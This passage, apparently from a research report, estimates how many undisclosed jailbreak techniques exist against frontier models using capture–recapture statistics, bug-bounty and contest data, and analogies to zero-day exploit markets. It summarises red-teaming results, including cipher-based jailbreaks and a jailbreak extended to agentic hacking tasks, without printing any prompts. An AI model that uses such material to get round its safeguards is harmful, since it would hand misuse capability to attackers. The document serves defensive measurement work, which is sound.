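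All of these numbers describe techniques that searchers of the same kind could find, so it is possible that nobody has found any of the missing 136 or the missing 45.

### Trials on software and AI agents

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) introduced these estimators to software testing. A fuzzer's test inputs correspond to individual animals, and the behaviours they trigger, such as a path through the code or a crash, correspond to species. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, so it does not sample at random. People who jailbreak models similarly build on prompts that worked. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved as testing went on.

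That result is encouraging for jailbreaks, but fuzzing works at a much larger scale. Google's fuzzing service was already generating about ten trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote. Anthropic's red-teaming programme for its classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), received 113 jailbreak reports through HackerOne.

The estimators are also useful when a search has found nothing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) considers a test campaign that has exposed no errors. An input that exposed one would count as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. Likewise, in the invented case, the first universal jailbreak would be a new technique, so the probability that the next report contains one is at most about 0.30. That limit is too high to be reassuring, and it applies only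 to people who search as the existing reporters do.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to failures of AI agents. Developers will want to stop testing as soon as the results look good, but an ordinary Good–Turing bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Li and colleagues built an upper bound on the chance of a new failure that stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on records of people using coding agents, where an AI judge had described the failures and a clustering method had sorted them into 538 categories. They drew sessions repeatedly from a fixed set of 4,961, so they could calculate the true chance of a new failure at every step. That chance fell from about 0.15 to below 0.1, and their bound stayed above it throughout in 97.3% of trials,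 against a target of 95%. Certifying that the chance was below 0.1 took about 3,000 sessions on average.

The bound applies to ordinary users, who encounter rare failures only by accident, whereas attackers look for them. It also does not account for how much harm a failure does, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A universal jailbreak that would appear in only one report in ten thousand barely affects the estimate.

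Theodoro (2026), *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture by using it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The test system kept its own complete record, so Theodoro could check each estimate against the true count. When real equipment failures caused the losses, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded 23 runs with damaged data. Without the log of the system's final state, which was the record least like the others, the interval contained the true count in only 10 runs.

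Theodoro's simulated failures matter more for jailbreaks. In one, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the final-state log could not capture. When that extra loss reached a fifth, the 95% interval contained the true value 18.7% of the time, but it was hardly any wider than before, and nothing in the output indicated the error. Users of the method cannot tell from the data whether the samples are independent, so they have to judge that from how people collected them.

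### How jailbreaks break the assumptions

The two-team formula assumes that every technique is equally easy to find, which is false for jailbreaks. Suppose a model has 200 techniques, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 180 hard ones. On average, each team finds 25 techniques, the two lists share 13.25, and the formula gives a total of 47. Because the teams find many of the same easy techniques, they wrongly conclude that they have found most of the techniques that exist. Estimating easy and hard techniques separately would help, but it would leave very few matches in the hard group, which contains most of the undiscovered techniques.

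Shared sources bias the estimate in the same direction. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study in which 41 participants in the expert groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing the same keywords. Two people who do this will find the same technique far more often than two who work from scratch. Public techniques aren't part of the private stock, so an analyst can remove them from both lists before comparing. If three of the six matches in the first example came from the same forum post, the lists shrink to 37 and 27 with 3 in common, and the estimate rises from 200 to 333 techniques, not counting the three public ones. This doesn't correct for matches that occur when two people independently make the same small change to a published method.

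Specialisation has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose there are 100 techniques in total, 50 using encoded text and 50 using role-play. Team A finds 36 encoding techniques and 4 role-play techniques, while team B finds 3 encoding techniques and 27 role-play techniques. On average, 4.3 techniques would appear on both teams' lists, and the formula would give a total of 278. If each team searched only its own half, the lists would not overlap and the formula would give no estimate.

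Software tools specialise this sharply. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, one Claude model found everything that Snyk's conventional scanner had found in ten of 17 types of flaw, and none of what it had found in four others. People who jailbreak models show signs of specialising too. Encoding had the lowest success rate of any family (9.4%) in the contest that *Guarding the Guardrails* analyses. But of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, 19 use ciphers. The comparison is loose because the models and the way the jailbreaks were selected differ, but it is consistent with experts using techniques that amateurs have little success with.

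Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on which lists are compared. Two lists from the same group of bounty hunters overlap more because the hunters read the same material and try the same easy targets, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Comparing a bounty list with one from a government testing institute could produce an error in either direction.

Fixes also distort the estimate, because the formula assumes that the population stays the same between samples. If the developer had fixed 20 of team A's 40 techniques before team B started, team B could have matched only the other 20. It would have found about three of them, giving an estimate of roughly 360 when only 180 techniques still worked. The population differs even more between models, so lists compiled against different models can't sensibly go into the same formula. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already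 Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes tests by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. Of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although Fable 5 went offline before testing was complete.

The estimate also depends on how jailbreaks are grouped, because the grouping determines what counts as a match. If two long lists were sorted into the 17 mechanisms that Maple and colleagues use, they might reduce to 15 and 14 mechanisms with 13 in common, and the formula would give an estimate of about 16 mechanisms in total. Matching by exact wording would produce almost no matches. Li and colleagues constructed the extreme case for their own method, in which every failure counts as new, and the chance of a new failure stayed at 5% however long the test ran.

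Matching errors make estimates less reliable even when everyone agrees on the unit. In one of Theodoro's two test environments, identifying actions by what they did instead of by an exact identifier cut the interval's success rate from 94.6% to 40.1%. Jailbreaks have no exact identifiers, so matching them takes judgment. In the first example, missing two of the six matches would raise the estimate to 300, and counting two false matches would lower it to 150.

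Li and colleagues suggest a definition that suits jailbreaks well, although they did not use it in their main experiment. A developer can count a failure as new only if the fixes for earlier failures would not stop it. This defines a technique by what one fix blocks, which the developer can test. Where no fix exists yet, it may be more honest to score partial matches than to answer yes or no. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares jailbreaks by their building blocks, ignoring any block that all of them contain. It divides the number of blocks that two jailbreaks share by the number found in either, and uses the result to discount near-copies, so ten identically built jailbreaks count as one. The two-team formula still needs a cutoff for what counts as a match, and an analyst should give the answer for several cutoffs. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing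 and Chao1 to language model outputs grouped at two levels of detail.

### From findable techniques to techniques in use

Even an exact value of N would not equal the number of jailbreaks known privately but not disclosed. It would include techniques that nobody has found, and it could miss some held by people who search in ways that no reporter does. Neither group can be counted from reports alone, because reports come only from people who chose to report.

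A second list, of techniques the developer finds in real misuse of its model, would help. If 35 of the 50 techniques on that list were neither reported nor public when the misuse took place, then about 70% of the techniques in use were undisclosed. Unlike N, this percentage is based only on techniques that somebody demonstrably had.

To turn the percentage into a number, the developer needs an estimate of how many techniques are in use in total. It could get one by having two teams search the same traffic by different methods and applying the two-team formula to what they find. If that gave 200 techniques in use, an undisclosed share of 70% would mean 140 undisclosed techniques. This would still miss techniques that their owners are saving for later, because those don't appear in the traffic. The 35 techniques also stop being private once the developer records them, so the estimate applies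 to the time just before the search.

The list is also biased toward techniques that resemble those already reported, because developers find misuse partly with classifiers trained on known jailbreaks. This makes the undisclosed share look too small. The best private techniques evade both the classifiers and later reviews, so they are the least likely to be on the list.

Traffic from people testing a technique before they report it makes the share look too large instead, because the technique counts as undisclosed until they report it. Developers have some ways to identify these people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that when Anthropic measured effort in a later round of red-teaming, it counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the access for something else. A developer measuring misuse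 needs to do the reverse and exclude the accounts of known reporters.

The undisclosed share also depends on whether one counts techniques or uses. If most misuse relies on a few famous prompts, 70% of techniques could be undisclosed even though 95% of misuse involves disclosed ones. To estimate the number of private jailbreaks, one needs the share of techniques. The share of misuse better reflects current harm.

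Researchers have already compared traffic with known jailbreaks on a small scale. The tool in *JailbreakHunter* (2024) displays real chatbot conversations alongside reported jailbreak prompts, so an analyst can see which conversations resemble a known prompt and which do not. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used much more data. It took 16,854 harmful prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt. Merging tactics with similar definitions produced 2,526 clusters from one log, 3,903 from the other and 5,688 from the two combined.

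Those figures imply that about 741 clusters appeared in both logs (2,526 + 3,903 − 5,688). The two-team formula then gives 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 tactics in all, 43% of which appeared in the logs. The study also extracted tactics from three published collections of jailbreak prompts and found 510, 280 and 5 clusters. Even if those 795 clusters were all different and all appeared in the logs, the published collections would lack 86% of the clusters in the logs.

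Neither 13,300 nor 86% is an estimate of undisclosed jailbreaks. A tactic here is much smaller than a technique, because the average prompt contained about six and many of the tactics were matters of style or format. The prompts only had to draw a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training, so many might fail against a defended one. Three research collections are also a poor substitute for everything developers knew. The study does show that the comparison is feasible with public data and an AI model to do the sorting. A developer could repeat it with its own traffic and reports and a stricter definition of a technique.

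### What programmes publish about duplicates

No developer, bounty platform or contest appears to have published the jailbreak counts that these formulas need. They mostly publish totals. The 113 reports to Anthropic could describe 113 techniques or a dozen. The seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* are too broad to identify duplicates. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* takes its 28 jailbreaks from bounty reports, government institutes and academic papers, which would be good sources to compare. But the 28 were chosen for breadth, so they don't show how much the sources' full lists overlap.

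0DIN probably has the best data. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. 0DIN contacts the affected vendor once it has agreed terms with the finder, and the vendor can ask for the full details. Developers therefore know or could know about most of the hidden reports, so 767 is not a count of private jailbreaks.

0DIN pays for duplicate reports, so it must record them. For a low-severity jailbreak, the first finder gets the full bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%. For anything more severe, people who report the same jailbreak within seven days of the first report split the bounty. 0DIN's public index includes disclosures, a leaderboard of researchers and a taxonomy of techniques, but no duplicate counts.

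A series of such counts would have a break at March 2026. Since then, a jailbreak has had to work on at least two categories of prohibited content to qualify (Eddings, 2026, *0DIN Expands*). Reports from before and after the change therefore cover different populations of jailbreaks, and the later ones contain almost nothing about narrow jailbreaks.

Payment rules also distort the counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, so anyone who found the same one later had little reason to report it. 0DIN's seven-day limit has a similar effect on its more severe jailbreaks. When second finders don't report a jailbreak, too many techniques appear to have been found by only one person, and both the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates come out too high.

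A programme could publish the missing data in a short table. For each model version and severity grade, the table would give the number of techniques reported once, twice, and three or more times, along with the dates covered and the rule for deciding whether two reports match. It would also mark techniques that were already public. None of this would help anyone carry out a jailbreak. Developers could also use the counts to rate severity. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores each technique partly on how easily an attacker could obtain it, and the number of people who have independently reported it is direct evidence of that.

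Two programmes could also compare their lists. 0DIN had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, and Anthropic has since collected reports through HackerOne. A neutral party could count the matches without showing either side the other's techniques. It would have to exclude any jailbreaks that 0DIN had already passed to Anthropic. With only 11 on 0DIN's list, the estimate would have a very wide interval. A contest could produce cleaner data by keeping all entries sealed until it closes and crediting everyone who found each technique, so that a second finder has as much reason to submit as the first.

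## Estimating the stock from arrival rates and lifetimes

The overlap between searchers indicates how many techniques there are to find, including some that nobody has found. A different calculation estimates how many people actually hold. It needs the number of new techniques that people find in a year and the time each one lasts before it becomes known or stops working:

stock = new finds per year × average lifetime in years

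If people find 100 techniques a year and each lasts six months on average, about 50 exist on any given day. Over ten years, people would find 1,000 techniques with lifetimes totaling 500 years. Dividing 500 by ten gives an average of 50 techniques at a time. This is Little's law, which queueing theorists use to work out, for example, how many customers are in a shop. Unequal lifetimes don't change the result, because the calculation uses only their total.

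### When the formula holds

Multiplying the yearly rate of finds by the average lifetime gives a good estimate of the stock only if both stay roughly steady for about as long as a technique lasts. Suppose finds have doubled every year and now run at 100 a year. If every technique lasts one year, the formula gives 100, but the stock is about 72 because the rate was only 50 a year ago. If every technique lasts seven years, the formula gives 700, but the stock is about 143.

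Software security is seeing this kind of growth. Stenberg says curl now receives security reports four to five times as fast as in 2024, according to Willison (2026), a programmer's blog. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. An arrival rate from a few years ago is therefore a poor guide to the current stock of software flaws. Growth is less of a problem for estimating jailbreaks that last weeks or months, because the rate has to hold steady only that long.

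The average lifetime also has to include every technique found. Averaging only those that have already ended gives too low a figure because short-lived techniques are overrepresented, and averaging only those that exist on a particular day gives too high a figure because long-lived ones are overrepresented.

Purchase records from two companies, iDefense and TippingPoint, make it possible to check the formula against real counts. The companies bought software flaws from researchers, told the software's maker, and later published the details with the date of purchase. Frei (2013) used those dates in *The Known Unknowns*, a report for the security-testing company NSS Labs, to count how many unpublished flaws the two companies held each day. The companies published 1,026 flaws from 2010 to 2012, or 342 a year, on average 187 days after purchase. The formula gives a stock of 175, while the true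 daily average was 152. For flaws in the products of five large vendors, the formula gives 62, while the true average was 58.

The formula is 15% too high in the first case and 7% in the second. Some of the flaws published in 2010 were already known privately in 2009, which inflates the formula's answer. The daily counts may also be too low, because they probably omit flaws that were still unpublished when Frei collected the data. Errors of this size are small compared with the uncertainty about secret stocks, for which nobody has such good records.

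### Exploits for sale in 2013

Frei then applied the formula to sellers that do not report the flaws to the software's maker. Four small firms, which Frei calls boutique exploit providers, together appeared able to supply just over 100 zero-day exploits a year. Endgame Systems offered 25 a year for $2.5 million, and Exodus Intelligence advertised 60. Frei counted at least nine exploits that ReVuln had shown in public and at least seven that VUPEN had.

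To estimate the stock, Frei assumed that a zero-day stays private for 312 days. At 100 new exploits a year, that gives 100 × 312/365, or about 85 privately known exploits on any day. The report's summary also gives a private life of 151 days, which would reduce the estimate to about 41. The 151-day figure comes from flaws in the five large vendors' products that iDefense and TippingPoint bought. The vendors knew about those flaws and were working on patches, so Frei was right not to use that figure for sellers that don't tell vendors about flaws.

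The 312 days come from researchers at the security company Symantec, who measured how long attackers used 18 zero-days before the flaws became public, so the figure doesn't describe the boutique firms' exploits either. The researchers counted from the first attack they could trace, which left out any time the exploit had spent unused. The sample also included only exploits that somebody eventually caught.

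The figure of 100 a year could be too high or too low. It may overstate the total because a sales brochure describes what a firm hopes to deliver, and two firms may have sold the same flaw. But Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, pointed out that the estimate omits exploits built by security consultancies or traded among criminals, and judged it almost certainly conservative. Frei also regarded it as a minimum.

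### How long exploits last

The RAND study of the private stockpile held by BUSBY, the group of exploit developers, gives much longer lifetimes. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after the group first discovers the flaw, with a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years. That range must be the uncertainty in the average, because individual lifetimes vary far more widely. A quarter of the exploits last no more than 1.51 years, and a quarter last more than 9.5 years.

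More than half of the exploits were still unknown to the public when the data ended in March 2016, so their full lifetimes could not be measured. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which estimates the chance of an exploit becoming public at each age from the exploits that were still secret at that age. If that chance were the same at every age, an average lifetime of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter became public within two years. A quarter actually became public within a year and a half, so the chance tends to be higher early on.

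Outsiders find a median of 5.76% of the stock each year, but exploits also die in other ways. The group's own researchers may publish a flaw, or a programmer may post a bug to a mailing list without realising it is a security problem. Sometimes a developer rewrites the code for other reasons and removes a flaw that nobody outside knew about, though the exploit still works on older copies. Some flaws never die because the maker has stopped updating the product.

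The choice of lifetime matters more than anything else in Frei's sum:

| Lifetime | What it describes | Stock at 100 new exploits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 151 days | Flaws that buyers had passed to five large vendors | 41 |
| 312 days | Zero-days that somebody caught in attacks | 85 |
| 1.4 years | Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders | 140 |
| 6.9 years | BUSBY's exploits as a whole | 690 |

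The last row is the least believable for 2013 because it assumes the firms had been selling 100 exploits a year for many years, but Frei describes a market that had recently grown a great deal. The third row may suit the boutique firms' customers best, because they also bought from outsiders. Bought exploits may not last as long, either because the seller offers the same one to several buyers or because the flaw was already old when sold.

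BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Times ranged from one day to 955, and 71% were 31 days or less. For exploits with a life of 6.9 years, 22 days makes no practical difference to the stock. It would matter a great deal for something that lasts only a few weeks, but jailbreaks need little development of this kind.

### Zero-days that somebody caught

Investigators find some of the exploits that attackers use. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days used in real attacks in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

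At least 90 zero-days were therefore in attackers' hands at some point before their patches came out. If each stayed there for 312 days, about 77 of them would have been available on an average day. This is a floor for all software, because an exploit that nobody detects, or that its owner is saving, does not appear in the count. The group may also revise the numbers as it learns of older attacks. (A few of the flaws may have been known to the software's maker while the patch was in preparation, and those would not belong in a strictly private stock.)

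The annual count has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, but that is weak evidence that the stock is steady. Browser zero-days fell to less than 10% of the total in 2025. Charrier and colleagues credit better browser security, but also think that attackers have become harder to observe. If attackers get better at hiding, the number of detections can stay level while the stock rises, and the same would be true of a developer's count of jailbreaks caught in its traffic.

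### What ends a jailbreak

A jailbreak leaves the private stock when it stops working, becomes public or reaches the developer, whichever happens first. Most jailbreaks that leave without a direct report do so because of one of four events.

A developer can quickly block a technique by retraining a safety classifier, without changing the model itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches its safeguards every 24 hours. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might get only a few answers before the next patch, because the attacker spends most of their time on other work. But the developer has to notice the misuse first, so patching does nothing against a technique that its owner is saving for later.

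The safety case also describes a way to test whether such patches work. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer writes many edited versions of it and gives them to different members of the red team. If most of them still work after the patch, the developer has blocked the original prompt but not the technique behind it.

A new model version can disable many jailbreak techniques at once, including ones the developer has never heard of, just as a code rewrite can remove a software flaw by accident. But as with software, the old version may remain in use. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 available after launching Fable 5 and sends it the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. A jailbreak that works only on Opus 4.8 therefore still unlocks a model people can use, although a less capable one.

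Retiring a model ends every jailbreak on it, and this can happen abruptly. When Fable 5 was suspended on 12 June 2026, Willison (2026) had a script sending it a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error message a minute later. The ending can also be temporary. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, any technique that the new classifier did not block could work again.

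A jailbreak technique stops being private when it is published, but it may still work. Forum posts usually appear before the fix. Bounty programmes try to reverse that order, and 0DIN publishes the details of a model's flaw only after judging that it no longer materially affects mainstream models. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* names six such techniques for the first time, all of which had worked on production systems. When estimating the private stock, the publication date of a forum jailbreak is a good marker of when the developer learned of it, but 0DIN's publication dates may come long after the developer knew.

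### One catalogue against three models

The most useful public evidence on how techniques fare across releases comes from 0DIN, which runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. In the test that Hall reported on 16 June 2026, 130 techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 without any new research.

If the techniques that worked on each model are simply those left over from the one before, 70% survived the first release (91/130) and 12% the second (11/91). These shares can be turned into an expected number of further releases. Suppose a share s of techniques survives each release. A technique then has a chance s of surviving the next release, s² of surviving the next two, and so on. Adding up those chances gives the average number of further releases that a technique survives:

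s + s² + s³ + … = s / (1 − s)

At 70%, a technique would survive an average of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, further releases. At 12%, the average is 0.12/0.88, or about 0.14, so most techniques would not survive even one.

To use this in the stock formula, we need the time between releases. Opus 4.6 was in use by February 2026 and Anthropic had released the three later models by 9 June, so releases came roughly six weeks apart. Someone who finds a technique at a random moment has three weeks on average until the next release, and each release the technique survives adds another six. The average lifetime is about 17 weeks at the first survival rate and four weeks at the second. For every 100 techniques people find and keep private each year, the stock would be about 33 at the first rate and about 7 at the second.

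The formula assumes that s stays the same, and it plainly did not, so neither number is a forecast. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, and gave the model a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. A developer cannot do that at every release. Older techniques that still work after such a change may also be unusually hard to block, and would then last much longer than 0.14 releases.

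The test itself has several weaknesses:

- The suspension of Fable 5 cut it short, so 11 is a minimum. If the full number were 22, the survival rate would be 24% and the average 0.32 releases. If it were 45, the average would be about one.
- The catalogue may have grown between tests. If 20 of the 91 techniques that worked on Opus 4.8 were new additions, only 71 of the original 130 had survived. The average would fall from 2.3 releases to 1.2.
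- The three sets may not be nested. A technique can fail on Opus 4.8 and work on Fable 5, and Hall does not list which ones worked where.

By late November 2026, 0DIN's catalogue had grown to 796 hidden reports, from 767 on an earlier version of the same page, and still listed the same 92 public ones. The list covers other companies' models and some flaws that are not jailbreaks, so its total doesn't measure how many techniques work on Claude.

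0DIN also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, and Hall's post advertises it. 0DIN therefore benefits from showing that a new flagship model is vulnerable on its first day. But a seller would be unlikely to invent a fall from 130 to 11, and Hall gives Anthropic credit for it, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the exact survival rates.

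### What Anthropic knew about the catalogue

Whether the 11 techniques belonged to the private stock depends on what Anthropic had been told, which Hall does not mention in the post. Under the terms 0DIN published in October 2026, four months after the test, a vendor first gets only an overview of the flaw and has to ask for the full report.

An overview may not be enough to reproduce a jailbreak. In that case, the 11 jailbreaks were private unless Anthropic had accepted the full details. Some might have been reported and others private. No public source shows which is true, so it would be a mistake to quote 11 as the number of secret jailbreaks of Fable 5.

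Subscribers could also see the catalogue, because 0DIN sells access to its unpublished reports. The paid plans include sample prompts and the models' responses, which subscribers use to test and protect their own systems. Even if Anthropic had declined every report, many more people would have known these techniques than if one person had kept them secret.

Whether Anthropic had the reports also affects how to interpret the survival rates. If it did, it could have trained Fable 5's safeguards against those techniques, and 12% would then understate the survival rate of techniques nobody had reported. If it had never seen them, the fall to 11 would mean that its new safeguards blocked about nine in ten techniques it did not know about.

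### How fast developers close reported jailbreaks

Leading developers can act within weeks. Within three weeks of the model's launch, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique Amazon reported. It worked on that fix while the government kept the model off the market, so three weeks may be faster than usual. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it gives no deadline for finishing a fix. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

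Developers fix some jailbreaks before they release a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute describes finding and reporting universal jailbreaks and working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks reported before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI could therefore address every reported jailbreak before launch and still release a model with undiscovered ones.

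Evidence from the wider industry suggests slower fixes. 0DIN gives the makers of AI applications up to 120 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the report, but sets no deadline for flaws in the models themselves. It advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to its unpublished reports, which outnumber published ones by nearly nine to one. If 0DIN published each report as soon as the flaw was fixed, this backlog would mean that many jailbreaks stay open for most of a year. But the backlog is only weak evidence about how long fixes take, because 0DIN decides for itself when a flaw has been fixed and earns money from unpublished reports.

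Many vendors would not start fixing a reported jailbreak. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the vendors it examined had disclosure policies that did not mention AI. Another 39% dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive reports. Many of these vendors make applications and data services, so the figures do not describe the few companies that build the leading models. But they do mean that a jailbreak of a smaller company's product may keep working long after someone has tried to report it.

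A technique leaves the private stock when the developer learns of it, so fixing it quickly shortens the time it stays dangerous but does not directly reduce the stock. A fix reduces the stock only if it also blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The share of finders who report techniques therefore matters more to the private stock than how quickly developers fix them.

Suppose people find 100 techniques a year, report 80 of them after two weeks and keep the other 20 for six months. The reported ones contribute about three to the stock on an average day and the others contribute ten, for a total of about 13. If people reported the 80 after one week instead of two, the total would fall only to about 11.5. If instead half of the people who keep their techniques for six months reported them after two weeks, the total would fall to about 8.5.

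The average number of privately known universal jailbreaks may be less than one. If outsiders privately found one a year and each lasted four weeks, the average stock would be about 0.08, and someone would hold a working universal jailbreak about 8% of the time. With two finds a year and a lifetime of 17 weeks, the average would rise to about 0.65. An observer who found none on a given day would learn little about the next month.

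## What bounties and contests find per hour of search

The one or two finds a year in that last calculation were guesses. Bounties and contests can replace them with measurements, because the organisers know roughly how long people searched and what they found. If outsiders working on their own find techniques at the same pace, then:

expected private finds = finds per hour in a measured search × hours spent by outsiders who keep what they find

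Suppose a contest finds two techniques in 4,000 hours, or 0.5 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, outsiders who spend 20,000 hours a year on the same model and report nothing would make about ten finds a year, some of which may be duplicates.

Nobody measures how many hours outsiders spend searching for jailbreaks. A plausible figure for one leading model is 50,000 hours a year, equivalent to 25 people working full time or 15,000 people spending a little over three hours each. Gray Swan, a company that runs red teaming contests, has an online community of about 15,000 people, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The true number of hours could easily be ten times higher or lower. There is much better evidence for the other number in the estimate, finds per hour.

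### Anthropic's classifier bounties

The longest series of measured searches tested the classifiers that Anthropic trains to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first search, for which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and about 183 actively participated. They looked for one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten prohibited questions. Anthropic estimated that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, by counting the short blocks of time in which usage logs showed each person was active and calibrating the result against a survey of participants.

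None of the jailbreaks in the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. More than 30 reports had a jailbreak that worked on the easiest question, and only four did on the hardest. But this version of the classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence about safeguards that a company could put in a product.

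In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

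*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports four later searches, each using eight questions against a different version of the safeguards. It counts a technique as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. People found 13 high-risk techniques against the oldest version, two against the second, five against the third, and one against the production version, which Anthropic tested on live traffic in December 2025. Four of the 13 techniques against the oldest version and one of the two against the second were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

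In the same paper, finders of the four universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours each. That average leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. People made 695,000 attempts on that version. At the production test's pace of about 114 attempts an hour, that is roughly 6,100 hours of searching, or 1,500 for each universal jailbreak. An estimate of how many universal jailbreaks a crowd would find should therefore divide its total search hours by 1,500, not 27.

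### Fable 5 and the meaning of "none"

Fable 5's new safeguards also had to block help with hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two bounties that Anthropic and Gray Swan were running when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The 1,000-hour figure comes from the public bounty, but participants in it attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on only one of the simpler tasks.

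The private bounty did target Fable 5, and it drew 2,000 submissions but no successful jailbreak of any kind. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours participants spent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan contest, where people made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging. If the private bounty was similar, its 2,000 submissions represent about 8,000 attempts, or only about 80 hours.

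The UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers succeeded faster, finding a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5's final safeguards. It got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as how to find and exploit software flaws. In about two more days, they extended the jailbreak to agentic work, in which the model carries out a task itself by running tools over many steps. The model sometimes completed several harmful steps but did not reliably finish long tasks.

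This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to complete most or all of the test's realistic attacks, such as writing ransomware or compromising a system. The institute's technique worked on a broad range of questions but not in enough depth to meet that standard, so in CNAS's terms it scored well on universality and less well on depth.

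Anthropic's definition is sensible for hacking, where a model that does the work is more dangerous than one that explains it. But someone who counted answers instead of completed tasks could fairly say that the institute found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon. The count of "none" was also interim, because the institute was still modifying its attack when the model launched and thought the changes might make it work on long tasks.

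Other testers' results were similar. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. Published techniques seem to have been nearly useless against these safeguards, but skilled people found new ones within hours that worked at least partly.

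Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* puts total red-teaming before launch at "thousands of hours". That figure combines hours from government institutes, private firms and Anthropic's own staff without a breakdown, so it is hard to derive a rate from it.

Claims made outside organised searches need checking before they are counted. According to SecurityWeek, a security news site, Anthropic examined one researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs, which may have come from its fallback, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of such claims, but the bounties at least test every success against a fixed standard.

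### What a search that finds nothing rules out

A search with no finds still limits how high the rate can be. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks independently and at a steady rate of r per hour. In T hours they should find rT on average, and under the Poisson distribution the chance of finding none is e^(−rT). The highest rate that is reasonably consistent with an empty search is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

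e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/T

The statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 finds per 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours without a find. If the true rate were higher, a search of this length would have found at least one universal jailbreak more than 95% of the time.
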